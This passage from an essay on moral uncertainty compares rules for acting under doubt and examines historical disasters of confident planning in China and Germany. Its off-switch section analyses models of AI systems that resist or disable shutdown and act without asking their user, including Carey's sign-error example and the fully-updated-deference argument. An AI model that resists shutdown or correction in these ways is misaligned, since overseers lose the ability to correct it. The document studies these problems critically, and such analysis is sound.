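People and movements most resemble the formal agent when they have an explanation ready for every protest. Suppose some officials think their plan is equally likely to help or to harm. If people protest against 90 per cent of harmful plans and 30 per cent of helpful ones, a protest should raise the officials' estimate of the probability of harm from 50 to 75 per cent.

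Now suppose the officials' ideology leads them to believe that selfish interests fight every good reform. They expect protests against nine in ten helpful plans but only six in ten harmful ones. The same protest then raises their confidence that the plan helps from 50 to 60 per cent, and ten protests they regard as independent raise it to 98 per cent. They have followed Bayes' rule throughout, but their false belief about who protests and why keeps them from discovering that their objective is wrong.

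Bentham explained Wedderburn's remark in much this way, tracing it to a Chancellor's income and sinecures. He may have been right, since people do protest to protect their privileges, as slave-owners did. But the same explanation can be used against anyone who stands to lose from a plan, including its victims.

Officials can check whether they are explaining protest or excusing themselves by asking how they would interpret a lack of protest. If protest raises their confidence in the plan, its absence must lower it, from 50 to 20 per cent on the ideological figures above. If they would also take its absence as support for the plan, they aren't treating protest as evidence.

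Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed a requirement that works as another test. A background theory must have some support apart from the judgments that already support the principle it defends. The theory that the protesters are selfish fails this test if the officials' only evidence for it is that the protesters oppose the plan. It would do better if investigators found that the protesters had lost a privilege and suffered no other harm.

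Officials who have already jailed the protesters can learn nothing from silence, because people will then keep quiet whether the plan helps or harms.

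## Adding doubt about what is good to the calculation

If an agent can't rely on protesters or its own unease to reveal a mistake about what is good, it can allow for that mistake in advance by spreading its confidence over several moral views.

Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident in a view on which some act is worth +1, and 10 per cent confident in another on which the act is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both views. The act's expected worth is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so the agent does nothing, even though it thinks the act is probably right. It would act only if its confidence in the second view were below 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent.

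The method protects only against errors that the agent has listed. Without the second view on the list, the act is worth +1 again, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that anything is missing.

A view on the agent's list gives more protection the more confident the agent is in it. If the agent in the two-good example is 50 per cent confident that y matters as well as x, it acts as if x had twice its true weight and loses only 5 per cent of the best result. If it is only 10 per cent confident, it keeps about one unit of y, and true value falls well below its starting level. It must be at least a third confident to avoid making the world worse.

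Small doubts have more effect when losing all of y would be an unlimited loss. With logarithms in place of square roots, an agent with 10 per cent confidence that y matters keeps about 9 units of it, and true value ends at 6.72, slightly below its starting value of 6.80. But if neither view includes a further good, z, the agent will still use up all of z.

### Rules for choosing between moral views

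*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the main rules using the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She is 40 per cent confident that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs matters too, 10 per cent that the welfare of all animals matters, including clams, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong.

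One rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever view seems most likely, so Kira eats the pork pie. The result depends on how she counts views. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions of it, and 10 per cent confident in egoism would have to follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent.

My Favourite Option avoids that problem by choosing the act most likely to be permissible. Under this rule, Kira eats the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. But the rule doesn't account for how much is at stake on each view, and it would select the act worth +1 or −20.

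MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a third rule, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The agent scores each option on each view, multiplies by its confidence in the view and adds up the results:

EC(A) = Σ C(T) × CW_T(A)

Here C(T) is the agent's confidence in theory T, and CW_T(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A if T is true. Kira probably eats the lentil curry, since the other dishes offer her a little extra pleasure at the risk of a serious wrong. MacAskill and his co-authors treat maximising expected choiceworthiness as the default rule and use others when the expectation isn't defined, for example when a theory ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another.

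### Putting moral views on one scale

The +1 and −20 in the first example were on a common scale, but moral theories don't usually come with one. Dividing all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change how it ranks options or gambles. But dividing the second view's scores by ten changes the act's score on that view from −20 to −2, which raises the act's expected worth from −1.1 to +0.7.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that a common scale exists, because choiceworthiness is like mass. Everything in the universe might have been twice as heavy without changing how any two objects compare. Likewise, two theories can agree on every comparison while everything matters twice as much on one as on the other.

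Their example is Sophie, who has always given her family's welfare more weight than strangers' and now suspects that everyone counts equally. If her reason is that it is arbitrary who her relatives are, she should probably conclude that strangers matter as much as she had thought her family did. If her reason is that equal weights are simpler, her family matters only as much as she had thought strangers did.

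Suppose she used to count a relative as 10 and a stranger as 1, and she is now 50 per cent confident that they count equally. If she were sure of equality, she would make the same choices whether she counted everyone as 10 or everyone as 1. At 50 per cent confidence, her choices can differ. If equality means raising strangers to 10, a stranger's average weight is 5.5 and a relative's is 10, so helping two strangers is better than helping one relative. If it means lowering relatives to 1, a relative's average weight is 5.5 and a stranger's is 1, so it takes six strangers to outweigh one relative.

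MacAskill and colleagues would settle such questions the way philosophers settle other ethical questions, by using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. That is reasonable, but it means the correction for moral error depends on further moral judgments, which may also be wrong.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that rules which avoid comparing theories can lead, over a series of choices, to a result that is worse in expected value on every theory the agent takes seriously. Suppose an agent divides its confidence equally among three views and considers three proposals. Each proposal gains 1 on two of the views and loses 10 on the third, which is a different view each time. My Favourite Option accepts all three proposals, because each is probably right. The total is then −8 on every view.

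### When the highest stakes decide

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can make a choice depend entirely on an unlikely theory. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth 9.99, and 1 per cent confident in an absolute ban on lying. If breaking the ban is infinitely bad, then 1 per cent of that badness is still infinite, and Doug must let the ten people die. He can't avoid this by giving the ban zero confidence, because then no evidence could persuade him that the ban is right.

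Finite stakes can have the same effect. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person. If someone gives this theory a one-in-a-million chance of being true, spraying a field and killing ten million insects would count as heavily as killing ten people. The problem resembles expected-value fanaticism, except that a tiny confidence in a theory replaces the tiny chance of a payoff.

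This sensitivity to stakes also makes doubt protective. In the interview *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*, Ord considers killing a million people to save a million and one. Under utilitarianism, the killing has a net value of one life. On a view that counts killing someone as twice as bad as failing to save them, the net value is −999,999 lives. An agent that gives the second view more than a one-in-a-million chance of being right should therefore refuse. Ord says he used to feel his theory required such acts, and that it was a relief to admit that nobody knows which theory is right.

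But high stakes can favour an atrocity too. The planner in Pinker's example, who valued utopia at a trillion lives, would kill five million people to raise the chance of utopia by more than five in a million. Even if he became 99 per cent sure that utopia had no special value, he would still kill them to raise its chance by more than five in ten thousand. His doubt raises the threshold a hundredfold but doesn't rule out the killing.

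### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) sketched an alternative as a metaphor, and Newberry and Ord developed it. The agent imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the agent's confidence in it. The delegates bargain as though a lottery will pick the option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party might win the lottery, so the large parties have a reason to make deals with it. But after the vote, the agent skips the lottery and takes the option with the most votes.

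In the first example, 90 delegates favour the act and 10 oppose it. Without a deal, the lottery is worth 0.9 to the majority and −18 to the minority. Suppose somebody proposes a milder act, worth 0.95 to the majority and −1 to the minority. Both sides prefer it to the lottery, so they vote for it without having to compare their numbers with each other's.

Raising the stakes of a view doesn't increase its influence in this parliament. Doug's parliament has one delegate in a hundred against lying, and the insects' defenders have one in a million. But this also makes the protection weaker. If nobody can think of a milder act, and the minority has nothing to trade on other questions, the majority wins 90 to 10 and the agent performs an act with an expected worth of −1.1.

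Voting also produces paradoxes. Suppose three views each hold a third of the seats. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Delegates who vote on one question at a time could also accept all three proposals that together leave every view worse off by 8. They could avoid this by trading if they settled a lifetime's decisions at once, but no real agent could work out the result of such a negotiation. Newberry and Ord consider it almost necessary to accept this kind of inconsistency to avoid domination by high stakes.

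Like the other rules, the parliament counts only the views that the agent has thought of.

### The off-switch game

An agent can also consult a real person who may know more than it does about what is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off (with a utility of 0), or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

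Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who knows whether the act is good will allow it only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain of 4 is the expected loss that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it does strictly better whenever it is uncertain whether the act is good or bad.

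The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot grows more confident. At 99 per cent, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, and at 100 per cent they are equal. The gain also shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e in the original example, so the robot should wait only if e is below 40 per cent. For a robot that is 99 per cent confident, the limit is 1 per cent. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only if it thinks the human is less likely than itself to be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that deferring to a fallible human is never the best choice for a robot with no doubt.

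Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a badly mistaken agent can use the same reasoning to ignore competent adults. The officials who attributed every protest to selfishness had in effect decided that the protesters were wrong too often to be worth listening to.

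*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives an example in which a small chance of error is enough to stop an AI from deferring to its user. Rob, an AI assistant, thinks a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking it has an expected value of 40, and asking her first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking. People lie to others and to themselves about their preferences often enough to make this a real possibility. Designers had hoped that making an AI uncertain about its objective would spare them from having to specify the right one. Neth objects that whether Rob defers depends on its starting probabilities, which are presumably just as hard to specify.

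In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a robot that knows things the human doesn't will sometimes avoid shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate a little can make the robot defer less to the human.

The robot's doubt must also cover whatever its programmers got wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that doesn't know whether a number θ is 0 or 1. One course of action is really worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, but a programmer's sign error makes the system calculate 2 + 52θ. It therefore expects either 2 or 54. Both are better than the alternatives, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. Its doubt about θ doesn't help, because it has no doubt about the sign. Carey argues that, to be safe from every such mistake, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter.

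### Agents that have learned all they can

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that doubt makes an agent defer only while people know something that it doesn't. An agent with other ways to learn may do better to avoid being switched off, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act on its own.

In the example above, a robot that could find out for itself whether the act was good would also get 6, but waiting for a human who is wrong one time in twenty is worth only 5.5. The robot would therefore prefer to disable the switch and investigate, provided that doing so lowers the value by less than 0.5. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits this possibility, because it makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information.

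If some doubt remains after the agent has learned everything it can, that doubt doesn't make the agent more open to correction. An agent that will always be 50 per cent confident in each of two utility functions maximises their average, which is itself a fixed utility function, so it has the same reasons to resist correction as any other maximiser.

A defender of the approach can answer that an agent that has really learned what is good doesn't need an off switch. The agent would also have good reason to be patient, because a thousand years of study would take up only a millionth of the billion years ahead of it. This is a good answer if the agent's starting assumptions allow it to reach the truth. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) gives a humorous example of an agent whose assumptions don't, an AI that has learned to serve human preferences and plans to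 fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. More study would improve its choice of colour without changing its plan to make paperclips.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent that defers to its overseer however sure it is of its goal. The agent has several objectives in strict order of priority, and it considers its score for the task only after ruling out acts, such as tampering with its off switch, that violate the safety objectives. It therefore also defers when the overseer is wrong.

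### Requirements that form a cycle

Eckersley argues that some doubt about the ranking of outcomes is unavoidable, because ethical requirements that seem compelling one at a time can contradict each other. A version of Parfit's mere addition paradox uses three populations:

- A has a million people with a welfare of 100 each.
- B has the same million people at 101, plus 99 million others whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each.
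- C has 100 million people, all at 3.

B seems at least as good as A, since everyone in A is better off in B and the people B adds are glad to be alive. C seems at least as good as B, since everyone in C is equally well off and average welfare is higher (3 against 2). But A seems better than C, because people in A have wonderful lives and people in C have lives hardly worth living. No consistent ranking can satisfy all three judgements.

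Suppose the agent gives each of the three requirements above a probability of being wrong. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of them, so the three probabilities must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one must be a third or more. Nobody can consistently be 90 per cent sure of each requirement. Eckersley proves that in any cycle of n requirements, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

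The agent could instead use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two of the requirements unsettled. If it left only A and C unranked, it would still hold that C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A. This implies that C is at least as good as A, so A and C would be ranked after all.

These theorems aren't a problem for someone who firmly rejects one of the requirements. A utilitarian who adds up welfare, for example, gets 100 million for A and 300 million for C, so they prefer C and don't need to add doubt about what is good. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any choice of which requirement to reject into a powerful system while people disagree so much about it. Learning from people's choices doesn't solve the problem either, since their choices between pairs of outcomes can form the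 same cycles.

### Acting on an uncertain ranking

Eckersley says an agent that can't rank its options might do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, search for a clearly better one, or do research to break the tie. He thinks none of these is ideal. Doing nothing, for example, can be a terrible choice in an emergency.

He suggests that an agent that has probabilities take the option most likely to be best if it leads the next by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, an agent that gives three options 50, 40 and 10 per cent would ask. But this rule ignores the stakes. The act worth +1 or −20 has a 90 per cent chance of being better than inaction, so the agent would perform it without asking.

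The agent needs to consider the stakes without letting them alone decide the answer. It can first check how much its answer depends on the common scale. That act has a negative expected worth only if the possible loss is more than nine times the possible gain. An agent that can't tell whether the ratio is 2 or 200 doesn't yet have an answer, however precise its arithmetic. It should then look for an option that isn't terrible on any view it takes seriously, even if it isn't the best on any of them, like the milder act that both parties in the parliament accepted. If it finds none, it should ask people who are unlikely to share its mistakes, and hold off in the meantime if waiting would do little harm.

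The agent will find it harder to allow for views it has never thought of. It can reserve, say, 5 per cent of its confidence for them, but it can't include them in the calculation because it doesn't know what score each act would get under them. The reserve can still give it a reason to prefer acts it can undo and to leave other people free to object, since one of them may already hold a view it has missed.

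## Historical cases of confident plans for a supposed good

Critics of maximising often point to past governments that chose one goal, worked out how to reach it and did enormous harm on the way. Such a case supports their argument only if the goal was at fault. A plan can also fail because its makers believed something false, silenced the people who could have corrected them, or allowed themselves cruel methods. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask whether the same planners, with the same goal but true beliefs, would have done the same thing.

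### China's one-child policy

From 1980 until the end of 2015, the Chinese government limited most couples to one child, with many exceptions. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how he "boldly and arbitrarily" adapted the work of the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* forecast that growth would hit the planet's limits within a century. Song had little competition from social scientists. According to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), Mao Zedong's government had all but demolished sociology and demography, while most defence scientists could go on working.

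Song's group treated a population as a control engineer treats a missile, as a system with a lever and a target. In the equations they published, p(r, t) is the number of people of age r at time t, and people of each age die at a rate μ:

∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂r = −μp

The number of newborns is

p(0, t) = β(t) ∫ k(r, t) h(r, t) p(r, t) dr

Here k is the share of women at each age, h is the pattern of births over a woman's fertile years, and β is the average number of births per woman. The planner controls only β and looks for the path of β that brings the population to the target.

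The target was a population of 700 million or fewer by about 2080, though China already had nearly a billion people. To reach it, the group recommended cutting births to one per woman by 1985, holding them there for 20 to 40 years and then letting them return to the replacement level of about 2.1. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned leaders that the population could otherwise reach 4.26 billion by 2080. The highest projections assumed three births per woman for a century, but the rate had already fallen to 2.7 or 2.8. Over four generations, that difference makes the final population about 40 per cent larger. The assumption that the rate would remain constant for a hundred years had an even larger effect.

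The equations have no term for what families want, or for what officials would have to do to bring β down. They also take k, the share of women, as an input, although the policy helped change it. *Re-examination of son-preference based on attitude structure theory* gives an average of 114.7 boys born for every 100 girls between 1980 and 2013. The usual figure is 103 to 107, and the difference implies 23 to 35 million missing girls. The policy doesn't account for all of them, since South Korea had a similar imbalance around 1990 without a one-child limit. But a family that wanted a son and could have only one child had a new reason to abort or abandon a daughter.

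Leaders foresaw some of the other harms. After two generations of only children, a young adult has two parents, four grandparents, and no siblings or cousins to help care for them. Marketplace (2010), summarising Greenhalgh's research, reports that leaders discussed a future shortage of workers and carers and decided that economic growth mattered more. So they considered ageing but gave it too little weight. The coercion of women comes closer to an omission. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations in 1983. Officials forced abortions on women who were pregnant without permission, and *Caring alone* reports that they also fined families several times their household income.

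It is less clear that the model caused the policy. Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child*, argues that a few aerospace engineers hijacked the decision. Whyte and his co-authors point out that leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, and that Song's projections gave them a scientific-sounding reason for it. Chen Yun, one of the most senior leaders, called for the limit in June 1979, before the leadership had seen Song's work. Liang Zhongtang, a self-taught demographer who took part in the debate and opposed the policy, also thinks Greenhalgh gives Song too much credit. If they are right, the leaders chose the policy first and used the calculations to justify it, which makes the case weaker evidence about people who follow a calculation wherever it leads.

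The policy also did poorly by its own standard. Births per woman had fallen from about six to under three during the 1970s, under an earlier campaign that was itself highly coercive. The rate then fluctuated for most of the 1980s, and Whyte (2015) notes in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* that it was higher in 1990 than in 1980. He cites a study from soon after the launch which found that a two-child limit, with a minimum marriage age of 25, could have met the official target of 1.2 billion people in 2000. A government that knew the demography and wanted only to meet that target would have had no reason to choose a one-child limit, though one that wanted 700 million still would have. The case fits the argument to the extent that an arbitrary target made the harshest option look like the only one.

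Officials judged the results by the same target. Their best-known claim is that the policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues explain that this figure began as an estimate of 338 million for the years 1970 to 1998. The estimate assumed that the birth rate would have continued its linear trend from 1950 to 1970, reaching 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. By then, the average had fallen to 22.0 in 16 countries that had started from similar rates and had no compulsory programme. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980. Some demographers think critics have dismissed the figure too quickly. Whatever the true number, this measure counts every prevented birth as a gain, including those prevented by the abortions of 1983.

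From about 1990 the government also judged local officials by the birth figures in their districts. Under a "one-veto rule", an official who missed the target could lose a promotion or his job even if everything else in his district was going well.

Warnings to China's leaders had little effect. Liang told them that many rural families found the idea of a single child unthinkable. In 1984, according to a second profile by Marketplace (2010), he persuaded them to try a two-child limit in Yicheng, a county in northern China. By then the stricter rule had been national policy for four years. Greenhalgh says leaders came to see the policy as a terrible mistake but could not admit it publicly. According to *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (2016), the policy ended at least a decade too late. China had 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, according to Global Times' *Nine provincial-level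 regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026), and the government now pays people to have children. Its neighbours reached very low birth rates without compulsion, so much of this decline would probably have happened anyway.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to make China an industrial power within a few years. Officials merged farms into communes, and the state took a quota of grain from each county to feed the cities and to export. From 1959 to 1961, between 16.5 and 45 million people starved to death.

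In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that rural areas that produced more food per person had higher death rates, but only in the famine years. They also found that the countryside kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, so the food must have been distributed very unequally. Their explanation is that the state set quotas in advance based on the harvest it expected, took a larger share from productive areas, and could not adjust when the harvest failed.

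In a simplified example, the state plans to leave each person 220 kilograms of grain and takes the rest of the expected harvest. The harvest then turns out to be a fifth below normal everywhere.

| Kilograms per person | Poor county | Rich county | Rich county, inflated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 400 | 440 |
| Quota | 80 | 180 | 220 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 320 | 320 |
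| Left to eat | 160 | 140 | 100 |

The rich county grows more food, but its people end up hungrier. If the two counties are the same size, their average harvest is 280 kilograms per person. The state could have left everyone the planned 220 kilograms and still taken 60 per person, but only by cutting its quotas by more than half.

The last column adds the false reports. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to meet national targets, and the state set quotas from the exaggerated figures. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this adversarial Goodhart, since the officials were using their superiors' measure to pursue their own safety and careers. Actual quotas rose as harvests fell. In the county records collected for *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the state's share of the crop rose from a little under a quarter in 1954–57 to a little under a third in 1958–61.

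Mao also made it dangerous to criticise the Great Leap Forward. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to him, and Mao dismissed Peng and began purging people who agreed with him. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that famines don't happen in working democracies with a free press, because governments that face critics and elections have a strong incentive to prevent famine.

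With accurate figures, the leaders would probably have prevented many of the deaths. In 1961 they began sending grain to the countryside, and the death rate fell. But they didn't adjust the quotas until that year, although the national death rate had at least doubled by 1960. Ignorance can't fully explain a delay that long. The leaders' objective was also at fault, because they valued industry and full granaries in the cities far above the lives of peasants. Nobody has worked out how many of the deaths were caused by the inaccurate figures and how many by the objective.

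### The sparrow campaign

The causes are easier to separate in one part of the Great Leap Forward, the campaign against sparrows. Farmers had complained to Mao that sparrows ate their grain, so he put sparrows on a list of four pests for the nation to exterminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. People smashed nests and eggs, and beat pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they dropped dead from exhaustion. According to Frank and colleagues, they killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

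Sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70 to 80 per cent of the diet of their young. Mao went ahead even though the biologist Zhu Xi had warned him that Frederick the Great of Prussia tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests, and had to bring the birds back from abroad.

Frank and colleagues estimate the harm this did. Nobody counted sparrows in the 1950s, so they use recent sightings and data on climate and soil to score how well each county suits the birds. They then compare harvests in 610 rural counties before and after the campaign. For each standard deviation of extra suitability, rice yields fell by a further 5.3 per cent and wheat yields by a further 8.7 per cent. They estimate that killing sparrows caused about a fifth of the national fall in yields and nearly two million deaths, which is between 4 and 12 per cent of the famine's deaths, depending on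 the estimate of the total.

The study has no direct records of insect outbreaks, so the link through pests is an inference. The pattern across crops supports it, since rice and wheat did worse in areas well suited to sparrows, while sweet potatoes, which grow underground, did better. But farmers had another reason to plant sweet potatoes, which the state did not include in its quotas. Frank and colleagues control for several other features of the Great Leap Forward, such as steel production, and still find the effect.

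The state raised its quotas in the counties that lost the most, apparently because it expected bigger harvests once the sparrows were gone. The government ended up with less grain when it wanted more. This was a mistake about facts, because a well-informed maximiser of grain would have left the sparrows alone.

The mistake also surfaced fairly quickly. In late 1959 the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, and in March 1960 he told people to stop killing them and put bedbugs on the list instead. The government reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. The campaign had damaged the grain harvest it was meant to increase, so the harm showed up in figures the government cared about. The one-child policy mostly harmed things its planners were not measuring, and it lasted 35 years.

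Frank and colleagues add that China's leaders learned from such disasters and, after 1978, turned from mass campaigns to gradual experiments. But in 1980 the leaders introduced the one-child policy as a national campaign.

### Scientific forestry in Germany

The political scientist James C. Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the forests of Prussia and Saxony, which officials in the late eighteenth century valued by their expected annual timber revenue. Peasants also used these forests for grazing, firewood, fruit, animal bedding, resin and medicine, but officials recorded almost none of this in their accounts.

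At first foresters only measured the forest. In one method, a team walked through a plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each size of tree, and hammered a nail into every trunk. They then counted the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left over from the number they had started with. From such counts and tables of standard trees, they calculated how much wood the forest held and how much they could cut each year. Later they rebuilt the forest to suit the calculation, clearing the undergrowth and planting rows of same-aged trees of a single species, often Norway spruce.

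The first generation of trees grew very well, drawing on rich soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The problems took about a century to become clear, partly because a spruce needs around 80 years to mature. Scott quotes a forester's estimate that yields fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The plantations were also vulnerable to pests and storms. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and bred ant colonies to replace some of what the clearing had destroyed.

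The plan did two kinds of harm. Timber yields eventually fell because the foresters, who wanted timber, were mistaken about the facts. This mistake was very hard to detect, since the people who planted the first crop were dead before anyone cut the second. The peasants' losses had a different cause. They lost their grazing and firewood straight away because the forest's accounts did not include these losses, and an official who counted only revenue would have taken the same things from them even with perfect foresight.

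This makes forestry the mildest of these cases and the closest to the agent that counts x and uses up y. But foresters first planted spruce to restore land that people had already overused, so the alternative was not always a healthy old forest. Scott also tells the story mainly as a parable about how states simplify what they govern, and does not try to weigh the peasants' losses against the value of the timber.

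### Causes that come together

False beliefs caused much of the damage in all of these cases, and in the two Chinese cases the government had silenced or ignored critics. Someone who blames the disasters on wrong facts, tyranny or cruelty can accept everything above and see no special danger in maximising. The remaining evidence for the argument is limited to the peasants' losses in Germany, the 700 million target, and the low value that Mao's government placed on rural lives.

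Most of the suppression in the Chinese cases came before the plans. Mao's government abolished demography as a field in the 1950s, more than twenty years before the one-child policy, and it punished hundreds of thousands of critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, before the Great Leap Forward began. This timing is a problem for a defender of the argument who replies that confidence leads to suppression. On that account, an agent that is sure of its objective has a reason to disable anyone who might stop it, so we should expect confident planners to jail their critics. Peng's dismissal fits the account better, since Mao was protecting the plan, or at least his own standing as its author.

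A single party with no rivals could both adopt an extreme plan and avoid hearing about the results. Because one-party rule made both possible, it is very hard to say what the same objective would have done in a country with courts, newspapers and elections. The argument about maximising depends on this comparison, which historical cases rarely allow.

### The 2026 study of ideological fanaticism

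*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay that draws on a data set of mass killings, concludes that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It defines a fanatic by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It explicitly distinguishes ideological fanaticism from expected-value fanaticism.

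They list 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. The ten worst account for 68 per cent of those deaths, so a few cases largely determine the result. The two exceptions in the top ten are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War. They attribute 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence, or 174 million, to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones. Totalitarian regimes account for 60 per cent of deaths from mass violence and democracies for less than 3 per cent.

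The authors classified the events by their own judgment. They say that they aren't historians, that some death tolls are very uncertain, and that reasonable people could group the events differently, for instance by treating the Second World War as one event instead of three. They remain confident that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence. That claim is plausible, although their definition of fanaticism makes it easier to support. Any regime that kills 100,000 people on purpose has shown that it is willing to use extreme means, so nearly every case on the list comes close to meeting the third condition. Fanatics therefore have to be distinguished from everyone else mainly by their certainty and hatred.

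A sociologist who read the essay pointed to Indonesia, where the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66 in a purge of communists that Western governments supported. She argued that a confident, respectable worldview can be as dangerous as open zealotry. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism had driven the killings, in breach of liberal principles. Another reader thought this came too close to saying that no true liberal commits atrocities, since communists also describe Stalin's crimes as a betrayal of communism. The co-author answered that secret operations break a liberal state's own rules, while Leninism calls for one party to hold all power. That is a real difference, but the exchange shows how easily people can attribute a mass killing to fanaticism after it has happened.

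The essay's numbers are weaker evidence about maximising than they seem, because they include only intentional killing and leave out accidental famines. The essay is about what people value for its own sake, and deliberate killing reveals that better. But the famines are the most relevant cases here, because a planner who starves millions while trying to feed a nation is much more like an agent with a faulty objective than a death squad is.

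The fanatics in the count also don't behave much like utility maximisers. They hate their enemies, treat their own values as sacred, and refuse compromises that would bring them more of what they want. In a survey the essay reports, 11 to 14 per cent of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan consistently said that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that we should create a hell for this if none exists. A person who wants that has a terrible utility function, one that counts some people's suffering as good. He would be dangerous even if he pursued it lazily, because the harm comes from what he wants. Some fanatics do reason that a perfect future justifies any sacrifice, as Pinker says of utopians, but the essay does not count their victims separately.

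Even if a perfect count showed that fanatics caused 69 per cent of these deaths, it wouldn't follow that a given fanatic is likely to kill. The authors roughly estimate that 500 million to a billion people alive today hold fanatical views, and hardly any of them will take part in a massacre. To learn how dangerous maximising is, we would need to know how many maximisers there have been and what became of their plans.

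### The record of the early utilitarians

Some people did set out to promote the greatest happiness, and their record looks good. The philosopher Peter Singer calls utilitarianism "a reforming impulse". Bentham defended the abolition of slavery, the decriminalisation of homosexuality and laws against cruelty to animals. Mill was the second member of the British Parliament to call for votes for women, and Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the next generation, campaigned for women's education.

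A simple explanation is that their theory counts everyone's happiness, so it avoids the common error of leaving out a group that matters. Bentham asked whether sex between consenting men made anyone worse off, which most of his contemporaries weren't asking, and he could find nobody. He wrote his argument around 1785 but did not dare to publish it, and it first appeared in print in 1978.

Grunewald (2022), in *Doubts about Track Record Arguments for Utilitarianism*, agrees that the early utilitarians did better than Immanuel Kant and his followers on such questions, but thinks people exaggerate the difference. Kant wrote outrageously racist things, but in 1795 he argued against slavery and European colonialism. Among the utilitarians, Bentham devoted years to the Panopticon, a prison in which an unseen inspector could watch every inmate, and seems not to have worried about privacy. Mill worked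 for the East India Company for 35 years and defended "vigorous despotism" over colonised peoples.

Grunewald also doubts that the theory produced the good opinions. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick were all English, and England had defenders of women and animals before any of them wrote. In the seventeenth century, Margaret Cavendish condemned cruelty to animals and Bathsua Makin argued for women's education. Bentham said he had first noticed the position of women when he was 11, presumably before he had a moral theory. Three men are also a tiny sample, and Grunewald is about 75 per cent confident that their record is very weak evidence about whether utilitarianism is sound.

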